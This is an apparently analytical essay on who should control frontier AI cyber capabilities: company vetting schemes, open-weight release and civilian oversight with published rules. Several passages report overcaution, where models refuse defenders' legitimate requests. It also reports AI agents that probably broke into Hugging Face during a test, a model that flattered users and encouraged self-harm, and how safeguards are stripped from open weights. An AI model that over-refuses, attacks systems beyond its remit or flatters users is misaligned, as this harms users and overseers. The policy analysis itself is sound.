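OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a known flaw in widely used web software. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write code that exploits the flaw. The version for vetted users wrote the code but would not run it against a live website, while the specialist model would do both. Professional testers need this kind of help to confirm that a repair works, but an attacker could use the same code, so safety at the top level depends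 heavily on the vetting.

OpenAI's vetting has already gone wrong at least once. The company found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply. It did not explain whether any unsuitable applicants had gained access. The episode shows that the company can misjudge whom to trust, but also that it can withdraw access afterwards.

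Vetting can also block too much legitimate work. Many defenders found that the leading models refused a large share of their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded by expanding Daybreak.

OpenAI's published results are harder to assess than Anthropic's because they are mostly examples. Its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Google accepted the finding and fixed the problem, which gives the result some outside confirmation. OpenAI also reported, so far without outside confirmation, more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, which it did not name because repairs were still under way.

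### Astra's restricted functions

OpenAI applied the same approach more strictly to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) classed the model's cyber capability as "Critical", the first time the company had given a model that rating. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test by experts, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file.

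OpenAI planned to sell Astra widely but to limit its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, whom Fortune (2026) described as a handful of partners. Everyone else would get a model with stricter safeguards. When OpenAI tried known kinds of jailbreak, Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Requests that Astra didn't refuse would still have to get past the screening systems. OpenAI warned that these safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work that had little to do with security.

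OpenAI intended to extend the advanced functions to Daybreak Blue, but in November it was still offering reduced refusals on Astra only to organisations in Daybreak Red. Blue users could choose between Astra with its ordinary safeguards and a less capable model that refused less. Access to Astra with reduced refusals had spread beyond the first testers, but independent researchers still could not apply for it.

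### Objections to private gatekeeping

Under both schemes, a private company decides which defenders get the best tools. An applicant who fails OpenAI's identity check may be able to try again, but OpenAI does not let its support staff overrule the result or explain the checks behind it. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. Developers can reply that someone has to choose, and that a defender rejected by one company can apply to another. That is an advantage over control by a single agency, but it helps little if only one company has the capability. The companies could answer much of this objection by publishing their criteria and letting an independent body hear appeals.

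Large firms also got access first, although a rural hospital or a small water company may be easier to attack. There is a good reason for this order, because when Microsoft repairs Windows, every hospital that installs the update benefits without having to use Mythos itself. Security companies can also pass on the benefits. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme that lets them build its models into products and services that other organisations already use.

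This works less well for a hospital that runs old equipment, cannot install updates quickly or has set up its network badly. Anthropic's June expansion of Glasswing brought in some healthcare and water organisations, but many of the new partners were suppliers to other organisations. About 200 organisations had joined by then, while Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools.

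Another worry is that developers profit from restriction. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Withholding a model from the public also attracts attention. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". But a company that limits its best model to 200 customers gives up sales to everyone else, so commercial pressure may be just as likely to make it release a model too early.

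Medicine provides a clearer example of a company profiting from controlled access. The active ingredient of Xyrem, a narcolepsy drug, is also an illegal party drug, so US regulators require strict controls on its distribution for safety. Its maker, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, patented a computer system for managing those controls and used the patent to help delay a rival's product until an appeals court ruled against Jazz in 2023.

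Outsiders also struggle to check whether a model is as dangerous as its developer claims. Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic has also published digital fingerprints of its findings, which will let outsiders check later that it has not changed the details.

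Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish, according to Anthropic. This suggests that Anthropic had grounds for caution, though it does not directly refute Schneier, because carrying out a long attack is a different skill from finding flaws in code.

A developer's judgement that its safeguards are ready is harder to check. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. A week later it launched Fable 5, its public Mythos-class model. The new safeguards may well have been good enough, but Anthropic judged them itself and had a commercial interest in releasing the model.

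### Where developers still need governments

Developers rely on governments even for routine vetting, since they use official identity documents to identify applicants. If a vetted user attacks a hospital, the company can close the account and hand over its logs, but only the state can search the user's home or prosecute. The company also relies on the state for warnings about foreign spies.

Government testers can supply some of the outside checks that the schemes lack. In April, OpenAI gave CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute access to GPT-5.4-Cyber so they could evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic worked with the US government before expanding Glasswing. The June export controls showed that the US government can also overrule a developer's choice of customers.

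A developer can restrict only its own models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic can try to persuade them to be careful, but only a government could compel them.

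## The case for open release

Some developers publish their models' weights so that people can use them without approval from a company or government. Advocates of open release give four main reasons: outsiders can inspect a model and repeat other people's results, small defenders and poorer countries don't have to wait for permission, no company or agency can cut off users' access, and a handful of firms no longer make all the decisions about AI.

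A model can be open enough for one of these purposes but not for another. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma divide an AI system into eight parts, including computing hardware, training data, source code and weights, each of which can be more or less open. Most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers keep the training data private.

### Four arguments for openness

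Researchers who have a model's weights can study the calculations behind an answer, which a chat service doesn't reveal. They can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies regularly retire their closed models, and that safety filters prevent some legitimate research, such as simulating abusive behaviour online. But researchers also need the training data to find out where a model picked up a bias, or whether its developer trained it on the questions in a test.

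The best example of the argument about defenders is from July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing open models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried commercial models, but safety filters blocked their requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own servers, so the stolen passwords and keys in the logs didn't have to leave the company. They finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

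OpenAI later found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test, so the attack did not depend on an open model. But the episode supports openness less than it first appears to, because OpenAI already had an access scheme for vetted defenders, and an approved user might have met fewer refusals. Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

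Hugging Face also has its own servers and plenty of AI experts, unlike a rural hospital. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many small organisations would have to use a smaller model or pay someone else to run a large one. Poorer countries face this problem too, although they gain in other ways. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that local developers can adapt an open model to languages that big companies neglect and run it where the internet is unreliable. Their framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.ai, which stands to benefit from open release.

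The argument that providers can cut off users' access became much more concrete in June, when US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers. A business that had downloaded an open model could have kept using it. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the withdrawal increased interest in open models, especially Chinese ones. It also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period came before the export controls, so lower prices probably explain more of the fall than fear of losing access.

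Users get this independence only if they run the model themselves, because a cloud company can close an account too. A government can also make it illegal to use a model, though it would struggle to delete every copy. Open release could also help people with implants. If Second Sight had published the designs and software of its retinal implants, other engineers might have been able to support its patients after the company stopped doing so.

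Open weights also let more people decide how AI should behave, because anyone who adapts an open model can change what it refuses, whereas the developer of a closed model decides that alone. Competition is another reason for open release. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser, accusing the leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open source competition". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

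Companies that favour open release have commercial interests too. In July, Microsoft organised an open letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 200 companies signed. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their own services. Open release takes some power away from the companies that build models, but Kapoor and colleagues doubt that it does much to weaken the few firms that dominate chips and computing.

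### Measuring the added risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue that analysts should estimate the marginal risk of an open release, which is the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. Critics often list the harmful things a model could help someone do, but the paper argues that this is not enough, because people could already do many of them with a search engine, older software or a closed model. Its method for estimating marginal risk has six steps, and one of its examples is software that automatically finds security flaws.

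1. *Identify the threat.* Analysts specify the harm, the attackers and their resources. In this example, individual hackers, small groups or states use an open model to find flaws in other people's software.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* Attackers already had automatic tools, such as "fuzzers", which feed a program huge amounts of unusual input until something breaks. They also had a natural advantage, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them.
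3. *Describe the existing defences.* Organisations use several layers of protection, so that one flaw doesn't give an intruder everything. They also run flaw-finding tools on their own software and pay outsiders who report problems.
4. *Estimate what the release adds.* In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws. A closed model wasn't clearly safer, because its developer would struggle to tell a criminal's request from a security tester's.
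5. *Ask how well people can defend against the added risk.* Language models had already helped a fuzzing tool called OSS-Fuzz to check more code. Defenders could also use AI to watch for attacks on their own systems, which they can see into more easily than attackers can.
6. *State the assumptions.* Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would still have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. They also assumed that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

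On those assumptions, they judged the marginal risk to be low. But when they applied the same method to fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk and no good defence. They also found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined had not completed the analysis, so those six could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk.

### What has changed since 2024

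The low estimate for cyberattacks is now out of date because all three assumptions behind it look weaker. Mythos and GPT-6 Astra can find serious flaws in well-protected software, which neither open nor closed models could do reliably in early 2024. Defenders have invested in these tools but have trouble keeping up with them, and few of the flaws that Anthropic has reported in open-source software have a known patch.

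Defenders still have better access to the best tools, but largely because Anthropic and OpenAI restrict who can use them. If a developer published the weights of a model as good as Mythos, attackers would get it the same day as everyone else. So one assumption behind the reassuring 2024 estimate now depends partly on the most capable models staying closed.

This doesn't mean that existing open models have made cyberattacks much worse. The Decoder reported in July that even Kimi K3, a new open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was far behind the leading Western models on cybersecurity tests. Open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones by between a few months and a year, so this may soon change. Nobel and colleagues also mention WormGPT, a tool based on an open model that criminals used to write malware and fraudulent emails. Both cause real harm, but people wrote them long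 before language models, and writing them is different from finding unknown software flaws.

The 2024 warning has come true for images. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered versions of open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The method can also miss risk that builds up over a series of releases. Each open model may be only slightly more capable than the last and add little risk, but ten of them together might add a lot. Tse and colleagues want developers to periodically review the total increase. They also complain that most safety tests still don't compare a model with what people already have, the comparison the method was designed to encourage. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their method covers only known risks and doesn't weigh them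 against the benefits of a release, so it cannot settle by itself whether a developer should publish.

### Nobody can recall published weights

The best objection to open release is that it is permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and sometimes encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published that August, because it had no way to take down other people's copies. Casper and colleagues say people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month.

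People with a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. If one skilled group does this and shares the result, ordinary users can download a version that no longer refuses harmful requests. The developer cannot see who is using that version or make anyone install a safer one.

Advocates mostly accept these facts. The open letter that Microsoft organised concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control", but argues that closed models are not safe either, since thieves can steal them and users can get round their filters. It also argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Closed models do fail, and OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face are an example. But someone can then fix the model or shut it down, and this difference matters more as models become more dangerous.

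### The search for lasting safeguards

Safeguards that survived tampering would remove much of this objection, but developers can't build them yet. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough effort and data, so developers can only hope to make this difficult and expensive.

The most promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Several studies have found that this greatly reduces what a model knows about biological weapons and that the missing knowledge is hard to restore. In one study, filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. OpenAI's researchers, however, found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues add that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example by connecting the model to a search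 tool.

Filtering is the best available safeguard, but it is least proven for hacking, the capability that has caused most of the recent arguments about access. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking at all. Programmers who repair flaws and thieves who exploit them both have to find and understand the flaws first, so removing one skill could easily remove the other.

Other researchers try to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge, or resist attempts to retrain it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best of these methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, which is very little compared with the training that produced the model. Some methods seem to hide the knowledge without removing it. Newer ideas include putting dangerous skills in a separate part of the model that the developer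 does not release, and encrypting a model so that it runs only with an authorised key. Researchers have tried the first only on small models, and nobody has shown that the second works on the most capable models.

Before releasing a model, developers can at least test how dangerous an altered version would be. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss for harmful uses and reported that they did not reach the company's threshold for high capability. This is reassuring about gpt-oss, although OpenAI was testing its own product and later models are much more capable. Testing doesn't make a dangerous model safe, but the results can give the developer a good reason not to release it.

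### Where governments stand

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. This position was sensible at the time, but it long predates the current generation of hacking models.

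The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave open models stronger support, partly because American ones could become the standard that other countries build on. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models. Nobel and colleagues criticise both documents for concentrating on weights and neglecting the other parts of an AI system.

Since then, the government has become warier of Chinese open models than of American ones. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in August 2026 that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The administration left all open-weight models out of its preview scheme. But a month earlier, the New York Times reported that the White House was leaning towards banning particular Chinese models, according to The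 Decoder.

Chinese companies have good commercial reasons to publish. Customers who might not trust a service in China can run an open model on their own machines, and free weights help a newcomer win users from better-known American rivals. The strategy seems to be working. The investment firm a16z reports that Chinese open models handled up to 30% of AI use in some weeks of 2025, based on data from OpenRouter. But a16z has a reason to emphasise China's lead, because it campaigns for American open models, and OpenRouter's customers are not typical of AI users. China's leaders support the strategy too. Fortune (2026) observed that President Xi Jinping and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were arguing for openness and against restrictions in much the same terms.

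China may not stay this open. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told Dawn that if models like Mythos are considered risky, China won't want them to be open either. Z.ai has already become more cautious. With GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, it first let vetted security partners examine the model, then offered it as an online service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests, according to Tse and colleagues. OpenAI also released GPT-2 in stages, but Z.ai started with chosen partners, and its model could do far more harm.

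The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act exempts the developers of many open models from some of the required paperwork, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, whether the model is open or closed. For an open model, protection against theft matters mainly before release, because afterward anyone can download the weights.

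### Openness up to a threshold

Many people who value openness would still not publish the most dangerous models. Anthropic says it doesn't want to ban open weights as a category, and calls for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei fears, for example, that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence against it would take years. He wants developers to test for this before release instead of assuming that defenders will benefit as much as attackers.

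Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three zones. Developers would publish green-zone models, release yellow-zone models gradually or only to chosen users, and hold back red-zone models. They would judge each model by what a skilled team could make it do after removing its safeguards. They would also set lower limits for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can add protections to an open model after its release. This seems right in principle, but the framework has no agreed numbers for the boundaries between zones.

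It also doesn't settle who should decide. A developer knows its model best but may lose customers to a rival if it holds back, and Z.ai helped write the framework that would be used to judge its own products. A government could set the limit instead. Cairncross said that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours, according to The Straits Times. That is an exaggeration, but the EU's computing-power threshold could become outdated, since developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power. The EU's regulators can reduce this problem by classifying a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

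In the United States, a legal limit would also face a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. These protections would presumably make it harder for officials to refuse a licence under secret criteria like those in the current preview scheme.

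Tse and colleagues argue that the right limit depends on how well a society can withstand an attack, so a model might be safe enough for a country with strong cyber defences and too dangerous for one without them. But a developer can't publish weights in only one of those countries, so whoever approves the release also decides for the other, whose government may have had no say.

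## The case for civilian control under published rules

Supporters of civilian control agree that some capabilities are too dangerous to publish. They want a civilian body to decide who gets them, under rules that anyone can read and courts or legislatures can enforce. Americans had a similar argument about atomic energy in 1945. The supporters of civilian control won but got much less openness than they had hoped for.

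### The fight over atomic energy

Two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, Congressman Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill, drafted by War Department lawyers, to replace the Manhattan Project. The bill would have put atomic energy under nine part-time commissioners and a powerful full-time administrator, and serving military officers could have held any of these posts. The commission would have had broad powers over research, including in universities, and people who broke its secrecy rules would have faced long prison sentences.

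Some of the project's leading scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, supported the bill at first because they wanted Congress to act quickly. Many of their colleagues in Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos opposed it. Army rules had stopped them from discussing their work with people in other parts of the project, and they thought such rules would slow science in peacetime and prevent public debate about the bomb. They also objected to the rush, since May's committee had planned only one day of hearings. They lobbied Congress and founded a national body that became the Federation of American Scientists. President Truman withdrew his support for the bill.

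Senator Brien McMahon's alternative became the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act created a commission of five full-time civilians and gave it the laboratories, the factories and all the country's fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs). The armed forces kept some influence through a military liaison committee, which could complain to the service secretaries and through them to the president. But in 1948 Truman refused to move the bombs themselves from civilian to military hands, and he began to do so only in 1951, during the Korean War.

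The act was stricter about secrecy than most of the protesting scientists had wanted, partly because news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while the Senate was working on the bill. Nearly all information about making atomic weapons or fissionable material became "restricted data" as soon as it existed, even if a private researcher had produced it, and stayed secret until the commission released it. The maximum penalty for passing it on with intent to harm the United States was death.

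The Atomic Energy Commission supplied radioactive isotopes to hospitals and laboratories but kept much of its other work secret. In 1947 one of its officials wrote that staff should not release documents about human experiments if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits, reasons unrelated to keeping bomb designs from the Soviet Union. In 1949 its scientific advisers met in secret to debate whether to build a hydrogen bomb. Civilian control had changed who made the decisions, but the public still could not see many of them, which is why today's supporters of civilian control emphasize published rules.

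In March 1946 a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson, with advisers led by David Lilienthal, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries would keep only safer work, such as medical research. The committee doubted that inspectors could reliably tell a peaceful national plant from a bomb programme, but reasoned that if no country could legally run such a plant, finding one would be a clear warning. The plan failed because neither side would take the first risk. The version that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working, and added punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It was also building its own bomb, which it tested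 in 1949. Lilienthal became the first chairman of the American commission.

### Deciding whether to keep a software flaw

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which decides whether US agencies disclose the software flaws they find, is a more recent attempt to put a secret decision under public rules. The rules themselves were secret at first. The U.S. government (2015) released an earlier policy, with some paragraphs marked secret, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for it. Two years later the White House published a full charter, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (U.S. government, 2017). It makes disclosure the default unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

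Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board. Three are defence or intelligence bodies: the defence department (which includes the NSA), the CIA and the office of the director of national intelligence. The other seven are civilian: the Treasury, the State Department, Commerce, Energy, Justice, Homeland Security and the White House budget office. Not all seven have civilian interests, because the Justice Department includes the FBI, which sometimes uses software flaws to get into suspects' devices. A White House official chairs the process and the NSA provides its secretariat.

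Suppose that the NSA finds a flaw in a popular make of router.

1. The NSA submits the flaw with a recommendation to disclose or keep it. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one working day.
2. Agencies have five working days to say whether they agree. If they don't, their experts have another seven to look for a compromise.
3. If the experts fail, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
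4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the router's maker, within seven working days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year until the government discloses it or it becomes public some other way.

The charter also lists what the agencies should consider. For defense, they ask how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage an attack could do, and whether users would actually install a repair. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence or police work and whether another method would do the same job. They also consider the harm to American companies and to relations with other countries if people learned that the government had known about the flaw.

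The process has large exemptions. It excludes badly configured systems and the misuse of features that work as designed. Agreements with foreign governments or private companies can prevent disclosure, and a classified annex covers other exceptions. The process also did not stop the NSA from withholding for years the Windows flaw that EternalBlue exploited, an attack tool that later leaked.

Congress has required annual reports on the process since 2019. According to the law on congress.wiki, the intelligence committees receive the number of flaws submitted, the number disclosed and the number excluded from review, by category. The public gets only the number disclosed and the number of those known to have been patched. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that the first public count came out after Senator Ron Wyden obtained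 it. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* put the number of disclosures in fiscal 2023 at 39. Ten of those flaws were reconsidered from earlier years, so the annual review seems to lead agencies to disclose some flaws they had kept. The appendix gave the number patched as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect it.

Outsiders cannot judge the process from these figures, which omit the number of flaws agencies submitted. Thirty-nine disclosures would be impressive out of 40 submissions but worrying out of 400. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its review, but it gave no total, and the percentage excludes flaws that never entered the review. Publishing the number submitted would greatly help outsiders and reveal very little to an enemy.

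The process may also be too slow for AI. *After the Flood*, by Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026), argues that it must change to handle the coming surge of AI-discovered flaws. Daniel ran the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. If the NSA finds flaws at anything like the rate Anthropic has, ten agencies cannot discuss each one. They could disclose whole classes of flaws automatically and meet only about the few that an agency wants to keep secret.

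### Designs for AI

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA decides which models to cover, and the administration has kept the criteria secret. Most proposed reforms would keep some review before release but change who runs it and what the public can see.

| Design | Failure it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers to demand information and test models | A developer refuses to cooperate, or officials act without a public legal basis | A developer releases a dangerous model before anyone has tested it |
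| Published threshold with classified tests | Officials pick companies to review for political reasons | Developers design models to fall just below the threshold |
| Cleared independent assessors | One agency sets the standard and nobody checks its results | The assessors depend on whoever pays them |
| Published criteria for early access | Well-connected organisations get the model first | Large firms help write criteria that suit them |
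| Reports to the legislature | Abuse or failure stays hidden | The reports leave out the most useful numbers |
| Appeals | A mistake or an act of retaliation stands | The answer comes too late to help |
| Civilian testing institutes | The only government tester is an agency that wants to use the model | Ministers tell the institute to keep quiet |

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to assess whether the developer is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request online access to the model or access to its source code. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose. A developer that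 refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. But the act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

These powers may be harder to use than they look. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, and the EU's code of practice doesn't define the "appropriate access" that developers are asked to give. A developer may well show a friendly tester problems that it would rather hide from a body that can fine it. This is a good argument for having a separate testing institute, though only a weak argument against having a regulator.

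Export rules show how to combine a public threshold with secret tests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the US government has for decades published the encryption strength or computer performance above which its rules apply, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, wants officials to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, so that a developer can predict before it finishes training whether its model will need one. Reviews would have a time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless officials used a specific legal power to stop it and explained why.

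The Federation of American Scientists began in the fight over the May-Johnson bill. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes up a similar question, objecting that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard for covered models and to decide which models meet it. The paper proposes bringing in assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and the necessary technical staff and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

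Such assessors need to be independent of the defence department as well as of developers. The department would choose them under this plan, and it already has contracts with them. The NSA is part of the same department. An assessor that depends on the Pentagon for most of its work may hesitate to point out the Pentagon's mistakes, so it would be better for a civilian agency or Congress to choose and pay the assessors.

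The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had access under unpublished criteria. If the criteria were public, a water company could find out how to qualify, and journalists could notice if an unqualified company got access.

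Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that legislators need the full framework because they are now trying to write rules for advanced AI into law. De Mooy suggests that officials report each year how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. If they failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the scheme unless Congress renewed it. These requirements are stronger than those for reporting on software flaws, where agencies can say that they don't collect a number and face no consequences.

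De Mooy wants developers to receive written reasons, with only narrow redactions for national security, and to be able to appeal to another government authority. RUSI asks what recourse people have if an access scheme excludes them. They probably need a faster procedure than developers do. If a hospital has to wait six months to win an appeal for a defensive tool, attackers may have an equivalent by then.

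Civilian testing institutes already exist in the United States and Britain, but they test unreleased models by agreement with the developers. Officials also reportedly told the American institute, CAISI, to pause its public reports. Congress could fix this by requiring CAISI to publish its reports, except for details that would help an attacker.

### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 borrows some of these ideas but leaves control with the six companies that signed it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure that they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives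 both sets of findings and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. The companies will set the standards together, and in December they agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to TNOnline's *EUA*. CNA reports that under the deadlines they accepted that month, each company will hire its auditor and announce a process for introducing its controls by 31 December, but has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for those controls in place. The first auditors may therefore start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

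The accord could still do some good. An outside auditor can find problems that a company's own staff missed or chose not to report, and directors who receive a bad report will find it harder to claim ignorance later. But each company hires its own auditor, and the commitments listed in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) include no penalties and no duty to publish the audit results. The law firm adds that regular meetings between competitors to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

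Government supervision of AI is not clearly civilian either. The task force that President Trump announced in October has four leaders. One is the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and another is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. The other two run the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office.

The accord says it may make sense "over time" to turn its commitments into law, but some legislators are already acting. Illinois now requires safety audits, California has created a process for validating AI auditors, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover risk management and independent evaluation. De Mooy mentions another bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes audits and security testing.

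### Gaming, expertise and capture

Companies can game a published threshold. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, using limits on computing performance and on how fast chips exchange data. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data slowly enough to stay below the limit. The government took a year to close the gap. AI developers could get around a threshold based on computing power even more easily. Such limits become outdated, and De Mooy points out that developers can also make a model much more capable after its main training without crossing them.

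The best reply is to use the threshold only to decide which models get a closer look. Officials can still examine a model below the threshold if they have evidence that it is dangerous, and test it again after major changes. This gives officials back some of the discretion that published rules are supposed to limit, so they should have to explain any exception in writing. If the threshold were secret, a developer that wanted to cooperate couldn't tell whether it needed to.

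A more serious objection is that civilian officials may lack the skill or the secret information to judge a dangerous capability. The Atomic Energy Commission avoided this problem by taking over Los Alamos and its staff. No AI regulator is likely to own the leading laboratories, and companies can pay engineers far more than governments can. But the NSA could run the classified tests and give advice, while a civilian body made the decision with help from its own cleared experts. The review of software flaws already works partly like this, since the NSA takes part but cannot outvote everyone else.

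Armed forces may also find civilian regulators too slow, but a dispute over freeze-dried plasma suggests that Congress can make a regulator faster without replacing it. In 2017 the Pentagon wanted the power to authorise some unapproved medical products for its troops, largely because it was tired of waiting for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve the plasma, a blood product that medics can carry into battle. The FDA and some legislators objected. Congress settled on a law that left the decision with the FDA but told it to give military needs priority. In July 2018 the FDA authorised a French plasma product for military use. Plasma is a treatment, but the FDA also decides whether new drugs and implants that might enhance a healthy soldier can go on sale.

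Regulators can also grow too close to the companies they supervise. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and making it safe, and critics accused it of neglecting safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that small AI developers already complain of favouritism, saying the government has discussed its framework with large developers while keeping it private. Publishing the rules would let small companies see whether the rules favour large ones, though it wouldn't stop large companies from lobbying for rules that do.

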